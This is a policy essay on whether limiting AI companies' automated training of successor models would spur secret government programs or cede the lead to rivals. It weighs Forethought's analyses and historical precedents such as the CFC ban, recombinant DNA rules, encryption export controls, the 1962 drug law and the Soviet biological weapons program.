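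The government would find it hard to build a frontier model with its own equipment. El Capitan, a supercomputer that the Energy Department uses for nuclear weapons research, has about 44,500 AI chips, each roughly as fast as an Nvidia H100 on paper. By Cottier and Bye's figures, Colossus 2 has the capacity of more than a million H100s, so El Capitan has about 4 percent as much. Solstice, which the department and its partners announced in October 2025, would use 100,000 newer Nvidia chips and have about a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity. To train a frontier model soon, the government would therefore have to rent or take over a company's data center.

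A state program for successor training would probably need the company's staff as well. Most federal employees earn less than $200,000 a year, far below what leading AI researchers can earn in industry. The government usually gets around this by hiring a contractor, as it does to run its nuclear weapons laboratories. The program might therefore look a lot like today's companies, with many of the same people working on the same chips, but under a secret contract.

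### Whether a state program would be more dangerous

Most of the analysis concerns a more extreme case, in which one government-backed project replaces all the others. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares such a project with several competing ones. Forethought's best guess, which it describes as very uncertain, is that a single project would be worse because it would give too few people too much power.

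In a single project, companies would no longer have to beat each other and could spend more time on safety. A project that pooled all Western compute might also move faster at first and build a larger lead over China, which would let it slow down at the most dangerous stage. But bureaucracy and a lack of competing ideas could erode this advantage. China might pool its own compute in response, or try to slow the United States down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Politicians who had justified the project by the need to beat China might also find it hard to slow down once they were ahead.

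Centralizing the work would also have mixed effects on security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would be a more valuable target than any one company, so spies would try harder and start earlier. Forethought thinks centralization would probably do more to stop criminals and small states from stealing a model than to stop China. The government could also protect several companies, or require them to meet a high security standard, without taking over their research, so the need for strong security is a better argument for government help than for a government laboratory.

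The main argument against a single project is that it could concentrate power within the country. When several companies compete, each has a reason to expose the others' faults and to sell its best models widely. A single project has neither incentive. A few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves, or secretly train it to obey them, and most outsiders would lack the expertise to notice. Forethought accepts that a government could write checks and balances into the project's rules. But the officials who control the only project can change those rules, and unlike a company, they would not lose customers by withholding the best models.

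A limit on companies could lead to a secret state program that trains successor models freely while the companies obey the limit. Neither of Forethought's alternatives describes this outcome. The companies would still compete with each other, so the country would not gain the main benefit of having one project. The government would also have better AI than anyone it governs. For someone who worries about concentrated power, this may be worse than a single project that everyone knows about.

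How much this matters depends on which danger a person fears most. The Forethought researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many of their colleagues do, and say a higher estimate could change their conclusion. Someone who thinks misalignment is by far the greatest danger might accept a good deal of concentrated power in exchange for a slower race. But that exchange makes sense only if a state program is slower or more careful, and a program that officials created to get around a limit is unlikely to be either.

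Secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. METR's staff could criticize Anthropic's risk assessments in public, and under California's law, employees could take concerns about their company's models to the state attorney general. In a classified program, both groups would need clearance, and they could lawfully report problems only to a few recipients, such as an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. Those bodies have powers that METR lacks, such as demanding documents, but they would need many more AI specialists to use those powers well.

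A state program also seems easier to limit by treaty. A government can promise to stop its own program, while a company can't sign a treaty, and one program has fewer sites to inspect than five companies do. But the government would first have to admit that the program existed and let foreign inspectors into one of its most secret places. Rivals would suspect a second, hidden program, especially since the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons program after signing a treaty that banned such programs. In a stag hunt, that suspicion is enough to make each side race.

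A joint limit that covered only companies would be nearly useless between the United States and China, because each government could comply on paper and continue the work in its own laboratories. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would count chips regardless of who owns them, which avoids the problem as long as governments let inspectors into military data centers. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a more radical solution, in which several governments develop AGI together. A country that takes part in a project has less reason to fear it, although the participants would also have to share secrets with each other.

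Forethought's more practical suggestion is to improve whichever arrangement a country ends up with. A central project could do only the pretraining and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. If several projects remain, any training run for a significantly more capable model could require a central body's approval. Forethought therefore presents human approval as a way to make competition between companies safer and so weaken the case for a government takeover.

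### States that would have come anyway

A limit causes a state program only if the program would not have existed without it. The American record so far suggests other causes. The commission recommended its Manhattan Project in 2024 because of competition with China, when no American law restricted private training runs. There was still no such restriction when a president who opposes limits launched the Genesis Mission.

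Older cases show that states do secret research even when private researchers are free to do the same work. Between 1969 and 1974, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Academics in the United States discovered it independently and began publishing it in 1976, but GCHQ's work stayed secret until 1997. GCHQ did the research because it had a use for it, not because restrictions had pushed the work into the agency.

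In atomic energy, the state program came before the limits on private work, the reverse of what the argument predicts. The Manhattan Project built the bomb, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then gave the government a monopoly over nuclear material and most facilities for producing it. The government restricted private work to protect what it was already doing, though someone who looked only at the late 1940s might conclude that the ban had caused the large secret state program.

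The same confusion could arise with AI. An alarming new model might lead Congress to restrict companies and the Pentagon to start its own program in the same month, even if neither decision caused the other.

A small calculation shows why the difference matters. As before, let *u* be the chance of disaster when companies work without a limit and *s* the chance when they obey one. Let *g* be the chance of disaster if a state program ignores the limit and sets the pace. If the chance of such a program is *n* without a limit and *m* with one, the limit reduces the total risk as long as

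(1 − *m*)*s* + *mg* < (1 − *n*)*u* + *ng*.

Suppose that *u* is 10 percent, *s* is 6 percent and *g* is 15 percent, and that a limit makes a state program 60 percent likely. If there would otherwise be no chance of a state program, the limit raises the total risk from 10 to 11.4 percent. But if a state program was 40 percent likely anyway, the limit lowers the risk slightly, from 12 to 11.4 percent. The limit would then increase the risk only if it made a state program more than about 67 percent likely. If state programs are much more dangerous, with *g* at 30 percent, that threshold falls to 50 percent. An objector therefore has to show that the limit makes a state program considerably more likely, not just that one is likely.

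### Hiding a program, and tracing its cause

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Similarly, if a secret state AI program recruited dozens of leading researchers, their colleagues would notice that they had changed jobs and stopped talking about their work.

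Automated research weakens this kind of evidence. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, but a program in which AI does most of the research might need only a few hundred. It would still need chips and electricity. Foreign analysts could estimate a new American site's capacity from satellite images, as Cottier and Bye did for Huawei's, but they could not tell what the chips were doing. A government that rented part of a company's existing data center could conceal the purpose of a training run without hiding a building.

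A state security program would be hardest to hide from the company whose chips and engineers it used, so a domestic approval rule could require data center operators to report every very large run, including runs for the government, to an official with a security clearance. These reports would not reveal the program to the public or China, but they would make it harder for one agency to act without the rest of the government knowing.

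To show that a limit had caused the shift, a researcher could look at which kinds of AI work agencies expanded afterward. A state program that began after the limit would not be enough evidence by itself. If the limit covered only successor training, and agencies then rapidly expanded their successor training but not their use of AI for translation or logistics, the limit would be a likely cause. If all of this work grew together, the growing power of AI would be the better explanation.

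Countries without the limit could serve as a comparison. If government spending on frontier training rose by $3 billion a year in countries that restricted their companies and by $2 billion in similar countries that did not, the limit would account for about $1 billion of the increase. Nobody is likely to get reliable figures of this kind, because so few countries are at the frontier and much of the spending is secret.

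Evidence about particular projects would be more convincing. For example, a company might fail to get approval for a training run and then carry it out under a defense contract with the same staff. Internal documents might show that officials proposed a program because the law had stopped a supplier from delivering a better model. Requests for exemptions would be an early warning. Legislators could require agencies to report each request to Congress and to publish a count even when the details are classified.

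## What became of earlier warnings that safety rules would cost the lead

Nobody can yet check the forecast that limiting automated AI research would help less careful rivals. But people have made similar forecasts about other safety rules, some of which are now more than fifty years old. A case is worth comparing if someone warned that a restriction would benefit rivals, a government adopted it anyway, and historians or economists can observe the outcome. The limits on ozone-destroying chemicals, the early American rules on genetic engineering, the export controls on encryption and the American decision to give up biological weapons all meet these criteria. The 1962 US drug law is a weaker match.

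Economists' studies of many rules at once are a better place to start than single cases, which are easy to pick to suit an argument.

### Forecast costs and actual costs

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared regulators' cost forecasts for 28 rules, most of them on pollution or workplace safety, with the actual costs. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

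Part of this gap arose because the rules removed less pollution than planned, which often lowered their total cost. For rules from the two main federal agencies, regulators underestimated the cost of removing each unit of pollution about as often as they overestimated it. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), an earlier version of the study, gives the example of a 1976 standard for coke ovens. Companies spent far less than regulators expected, mainly because many of them did not fully comply. A rule requiring human approval of training runs could also cost less than expected because companies did not fully comply.

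In other cases people found cheaper ways to comply. Before the United States let power companies trade permits to emit sulfur dioxide, industry estimates of the cost ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but by the late 1990s permits sold for about $150. Operators learned to burn much more low-sulfur coal in old boilers, and the equipment that cleans exhaust gases worked better than expected. Officials also thought that a limit on one toxic chemical would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but the farmers changed their practices and had to destroy only three.

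These results are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. The study counts direct costs, such as equipment and operating expenses, but leaves out discouraged investment and slower innovation. A frontier developer that has to wait 90 days spends almost nothing on equipment but fears slower innovation, which the study excludes. Harrington and colleagues also point out that rulemaking takes years, which gives companies time to invent cheaper methods. A rule that took effect at once might have cost about as much as its opponents predicted.

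### Lost productivity and new inventions

In 1995 the economist Adam Jaffe and colleagues found relatively little evidence that environmental rules had done much harm to competitiveness. Dechezleprêtre and Sato concluded in 2017 that hundreds of later studies had strengthened this finding. The largest factory study they cite found that productivity at polluting plants fell by 4.8 percent in strictly regulated American counties, with almost all of the drop in the first year. Oil refineries around Los Angeles, which faced stricter air pollution rules, also became less productive at first but overtook refineries elsewhere within a few years. The OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* reports that Europe's carbon market cut emissions by 10 percent between 2005 and 2012, and that its effects on companies were either insignificant or positive.

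Whether a 4.8 percent loss of productivity is small depends on how fast an industry moves. If productivity normally grows by 2 percent a year, a factory that loses 4.8 percent is about two and a half years behind. Factories can survive that, because a competitor with slightly lower costs usually wins only some of their orders. In AI, two and a half years is several times the American lead over China. The studies are good evidence that regulated companies stay in business, but they do little to show that falling months behind would be harmless in AI.

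The business scholar Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that strict rules can even help the companies that must obey them. The weak version of the Porter hypothesis is that well-designed environmental rules lead companies to invent cleaner technology, and the strong version adds that these inventions save more money than the rules cost. Countries that regulate early might then lead in technology that everyone else will need later.

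Dechezleprêtre and Sato find strong evidence for the weak version. Companies in Europe's carbon market increased their low-carbon innovation by 30 percent compared with similar companies outside it. The strong version has little support. Cleaner inventions sometimes replace other inventions. In the car industry, almost all work on electric and hybrid cars displaced work on combustion engines. Dechezleprêtre and Sato knew of no study that had tested whether countries that regulate first gain a lasting lead. Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, combined 103 publications on the hypothesis and noted little consensus on whether the innovation pays for itself.

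A limit on successor training might well lead developers to invent better ways to monitor AI agents, and a company that can trust its agents needs fewer people to watch them. But the people who develop these methods would otherwise have worked on something else. Anthropic, for instance, took staff off pretraining to do its recent security and alignment work.

### An aerosol ban and an ozone treaty

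Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont was the largest producer, with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont warned against hasty action and said that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed more than 200,000 Americans.

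In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, and few other countries followed. European companies kept selling CFCs for spray cans, and Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 percent of the world market because their country acted alone. By the mid-1980s, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the earlier decline in their use.

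The competitiveness objection was therefore largely right about the aerosol ban, although the estimate probably exaggerates the ban's effect. Johnson Wax had announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other big brands did the same because their customers were worried. American producers would have lost some of that business even without the ban.

The lost market influenced the debate when scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. By then about 70 percent of CFC production was outside the United States, as the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Decision Near on Curbs Against Ozone Depletion* reported in March 1987. Lee Thomas, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, warned that if America acted alone, other countries would feel less pressure to join an agreement. DuPont told Congress there was no immediate crisis "that demands unilateral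 regulation", according to Greenpeace's case study *Du Pont*.

President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers made the argument most clearly in a June 1987 briefing, *Stratospheric Ozone*. The council said that controls in the United States alone would "make U.S. industry less competitive" and give foreign producers a free ride. It still supported a strong international agreement, because ozone loss would cause many deaths from skin cancer and preventing it would cost relatively little.

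Some officials thought such an agreement was unrealistic. In a memo in the files of the Reagan Library (2024), one official cited Europe's continued use of CFCs in sprays and saw "little prospect of inducing countries to join a protocol in 1987". In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 percent cut in production by 2000. In 1990 they agreed to end production altogether. The official was right that Europe had not followed America's example, but this turned out to be poor evidence of whether Europe would accept a joint limit.

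DuPont had changed its position in 1986, partly because it expected strict American rules if there was no treaty. It also expected to make money, because CFCs had become a cheap commodity with low profits, while the replacements would sell for 5 to 10 times as much and few companies could make them. Even so, DuPont's support depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty's terms would not give European producers an advantage. An AI developer that fears a national law may likewise prefer an international limit, especially if it thinks it can earn more under the limit than its competitors can.

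*Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (Hammitt, 2000) compared forecasts of the cost of limiting CFCs with later market prices. Forecasts from May 1986 were much too high for the two most common CFCs and slightly too low for a third, used as a solvent in the electronics industry. They did not account for HFC-134a, which nobody could produce commercially in 1986 but which most new American car air conditioners contained from 1991. Forecasts from August 1988, after the Montreal Protocol was signed, seem to have been too low, possibly because people who had seen costs fall became too optimistic.

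The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The High Cost Of Cool* estimated that the CFC phaseout would cost $44.5 to $99.4 billion over ten years in American refrigeration and air conditioning alone. Even a burden that heavy would not have meant a lost lead, because the Montreal Protocol placed a similar one on DuPont's main foreign competitors.

The ozone case resembles AI in having a few large producers and a danger that crosses borders. But CFC factories are much easier to monitor than research, and CFC producers could sell substitutes instead. An AI developer barred from letting AI train its own successors has only a partial substitute, which is to do the same research more slowly with more people.

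### Genetic engineering in the 1970s

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, replaced it with a set of precautions, with stricter ones for potentially more dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into rules for the research it funded. The riskiest permitted experiments required a maximum-security laboratory, of which hardly any existed.

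Many biologists soon thought the rules were excessive. When Congress considered a stricter law in 1977, they warned that it would hold back American science, and some complained that Europeans could already do experiments that were difficult to do in the United States.

The rules affected the race to make human insulin in bacteria. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to use genes copied from human tissue, which required maximum security, so in September 1978 it took its work to a British military laboratory at Porton Down. Its competitors at Genentech, a new company in California, used genes that chemists had built from scratch, which were exempt from the strictest rules. Genentech announced its success that month. The restrictions delayed Gilbert's group, but the team that won was also American.

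NIH relaxed most of its rules on recombinant DNA research between 1978 and 1982, as experiments suggested that the dangers were much smaller than scientists had feared. Regulators approved Genentech's insulin for sale in 1982. American companies went on to lead the biotechnology industry, so the forecast that the country would fall behind was wrong.

The pause in recombinant DNA research is probably the closest precedent for a short pause in AI research. Researchers asked for it themselves, it delayed a powerful new research tool, and the precautions depended on the danger of each experiment. But those researchers had two advantages that AI developers may not have. Other governments, including Britain's, soon adopted their own rules, so rivals abroad were never entirely unrestricted. The evidence about the risks was also reassuring, so NIH could loosen its rules before they did much damage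 to competitiveness. If tests of AI systems become more alarming over time, a careful developer will not be able to relax its precautions in the same way.

### Encryption that Americans could not export

The US government treated strong encryption as a weapon until 1996. American companies could sell it at home but needed a license to export it, because intelligence agencies wanted to be able to read foreign messages. From 1992 they could get quick approval to export mass-market software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found such a key by trial and error in eight days, using about 120 ordinary workstations and a few larger machines.

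The computer industry warned that foreign customers would buy secure products elsewhere. One industry group predicted that American companies could lose as much as $60 billion in annual sales by 2000. Foreign competitors did appear. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Two programmers in Australia had written a free encryption library called SSLeay, and its successor, OpenSSL, later protected much of the world's web traffic. The American company RSA hired both programmers and opened an Australian subsidiary in 1999 so it could sell strong encryption abroad without an American license.

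In January 2000 the US government let companies export most consumer products with encryption keys of any length after a single review. American companies still dominated the overall world software market at that point. The earlier rule had created foreign competitors, as predicted, but they had taken far less business than the warning claimed they would. Nobody knows what would have happened if the government had kept the old limit for another ten years.

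The controls failed largely because anyone with a computer and the published mathematics could write strong encryption. They also set a fixed limit on key length while computers kept getting faster. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a 40-bit key becomes twice as easy to break in that time, so the protection that American exporters could offer their customers kept shrinking. A cap on training compute would have a similar problem as algorithms improve. An important difference is that the encryption rule restricted what companies could sell abroad, while they could continue their research at home at full speed.

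### The drug lag

In the early 1960s the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not allowed its sale. Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The law also made companies wait for the FDA's permission before selling a drug, whereas previously they could start if the FDA had not objected within a set time.

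A human approval rule would bring the same change to training runs. With drugs, the average review grew from about 7 months in 1962 to about 30 months in 1967. The number of new drugs fell from around 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. British doctors could prescribe propranolol, an important heart drug, from 1965, but the FDA did not approve it for angina until 1973. Critics called such delays the drug lag, and by the 1970s some were warning that the American drug industry would lose its lead.

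The law was only partly responsible for the fall in the productivity of American drug research, since productivity was falling elsewhere too. The economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas estimated in 1978 that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, and about threefold in Britain. If the British figure shows what would have happened without the law, the law and related American policies halved the productivity of American drug research.

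That is a severe setback by the standards of the AI debate, yet American companies remained among the world's leaders. One reason is that the law covered drugs sold in America, so Swiss and German companies had to meet the same standard to reach the largest market. Big companies also coped better than small ones. The delay mostly harmed patients, who waited longer for useful drugs but were also safer from bad ones.

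A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. The typical review time for a new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, and many drugs then reached Americans before patients in other countries. Much of the delay had therefore come from a staff shortage, and the FDA could shorten reviews without dropping the requirement for proof. A government that wants to approve training runs quickly would have to pay for enough experts before the applications arrive.

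### The rival that cheated

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep some ability to make them in case an enemy did. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons but did not provide for inspections.

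The Joint Chiefs' fear was justified. Soon after signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organization that pretended to do civilian research. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the Soviet program. They developed plague and anthrax that resisted antibiotics, and prepared smallpox for use as a weapon. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Western governments suspected a violation but did not learn how large the program was until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

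The Soviet Union signed a treaty and then expanded the work that the treaty prohibited, which is the objection's best evidence that a rival may not keep to a limit. Some Soviet scientists later said their superiors had told them that the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, neither side had a good way to check whether the other was complying.

But the Soviet Union gained no decisive advantage from its germ weapons program. It never used the weapons in a war with the West, and it could not threaten anyone with a program it denied having. America's nuclear weapons would have deterred a large attack in any case, which was one reason Nixon could give up germ weapons. The program also took money and talented scientists in a country short of both, and the only people it is known to have killed were Soviet citizens. In a major war, however, it might have given the Soviet Union a decisive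 advantage.

A secret program to automate AI research would be more useful to the country running it than a secret germ weapons program. Stored germs do nothing for an economy, while better AI could improve weapons, spying, industry and the next AI model every day. The United States could also fall back on nuclear weapons if an enemy built better germs. People disagree about whether nuclear weapons would protect a country from a rival with much better AI. Anyone who thinks they would has less reason to fear a rival that secretly breaks the rules.

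### Rivals who weren't racing

The opposite mistake is to race against a rival that isn't competing. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) describes two examples, including the American atomic bomb project. Many of the scientists who called for an American bomb feared that Germany would build one first. In June 1942, however, Hitler's government decided against a major effort because its experts thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to be useful in the war.

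In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. In 1961, the intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviets had four such missiles and the Americans had about forty, as the military analyst Daniel Ellsberg later revealed. The US Army and Navy had doubted the "missile gap", but other officials paid them little attention.

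Belfield and Ruhl do not blame the scientists of 1942, who acted reasonably on what they knew. It is more troubling that work on the bomb continued once the rivalry that had prompted it was gone. By the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe had found documents showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project at about that time, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

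Governments have underestimated their rivals as well as overestimated them. In September 1949 the CIA still thought that mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, although the Soviets had tested one three weeks earlier. Western governments also underestimated Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons program, for years. These examples are a stronger argument for better intelligence than for either optimism or alarm.

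American officials know much more about Chinese AI than the scientists of 1942 knew about the German bomb. They can download and test Chinese models, so they know that the rival exists and is close. But Americans may be wrong about how much of its research China has automated, and whether it would continue at full speed if the United States slowed down. Belfield and Ruhl cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can easily fake progress in AI and lead others to spend heavily on copying something that doesn't work.

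### What the record leaves out

The cases are few, and the way they were chosen affects the result. The test includes only restrictions that a government adopted, so it leaves out every rule that a warning prevented. If politicians listen most to the strongest warnings, the rules they adopt will be the ones where the warnings were weak.

Suppose that legislators propose 100 rules, that opponents warn against all of them, and that 30 would give rivals the lead. If legislators respond to the warnings by dropping 60 percent of those 30 and 20 percent of the other 70, they adopt 68 rules, 12 of which would give rivals the lead. Someone who later studied only the adopted rules would find that the warnings were correct for 18 percent of them, although they were correct for 30 percent of the original proposals.

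Officials loosened the DNA and encryption rules within a few years, partly because of the complaints, so the most alarming forecasts were never fully tested. Other limits, such as those on stem cells and plant biotechnology, mainly tested whether researchers or companies would move abroad, and that test was also incomplete where scientists found ways around the limits.

Above all, none of these cases involves a lead that could compound as quickly as some people expect in AI. American chemical companies lost a fifth of a market, but that loss did not keep speeding up European research. Genetic engineering comes closest, since better tools did speed up later research, but a laboratory that was a year late could still read the leaders' papers and catch up. These cases are a fair guide if AI progress turns out to be more gradual, but they make the objection look weaker than it is if automated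 research gives the leader a permanent advantage.

### Telling a sound warning from an unsound one

| Restriction | Could rivals ignore it? | Alternatives for those who obeyed | What they lost to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aerosol ban, 1978 | Yes | Other propellants | Up to a fifth of the world CFC market |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Mostly not | New chemicals and processes | Little |
| Recombinant DNA rules, 1976 | In part | Safer methods, work abroad | Time, for some laboratories |
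| Encryption export controls, 1990s | Yes | Subsidiaries abroad | Some sales |
| US drug law, 1962 | Not in the American market | Few | Little |
| End of US biological weapons, 1969 | Yes, by cheating | Nuclear deterrence | No decisive advantage |

The cases differ most clearly in whether rivals could ignore the rule and still reach the same customers. The size of the burden was a poor guide to who would benefit. American producers lost a large share of the CFC market when Europeans could keep selling, but American drug companies kept their lead under a law that imposed a much heavier burden.

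Ignoring a rule did not by itself give a rival the lead. The Soviet Union completely ignored the ban on biological weapons but gained little, because the weapons added little to what it could already do. A warning is stronger when the people making it explain how the rival would use its advantage and why the other side couldn't respond in time. DuPont's figures for sales and jobs in the 1970s showed only that CFCs were valuable, which nobody doubted.

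The better warnings also concerned rules that couldn't adapt. The 40-bit limit on exported encryption became harder to defend as computers got faster. NIH, by contrast, could change its laboratory rules as it learned more. This favors AI limits with a set review date and thresholds that an agency can raise or lower without a new law.

Another way to test the objection is to ask the people who raise it what rule they would accept. Reagan's economic advisers opposed American controls on CFCs but supported the same kind of controls in a treaty, so their concern about competitors was probably genuine. A company that fears only its rivals should be willing to accept a limit that binds them equally and that inspectors can check. If it opposes that limit too, it has some other objection, which is the one to answer.
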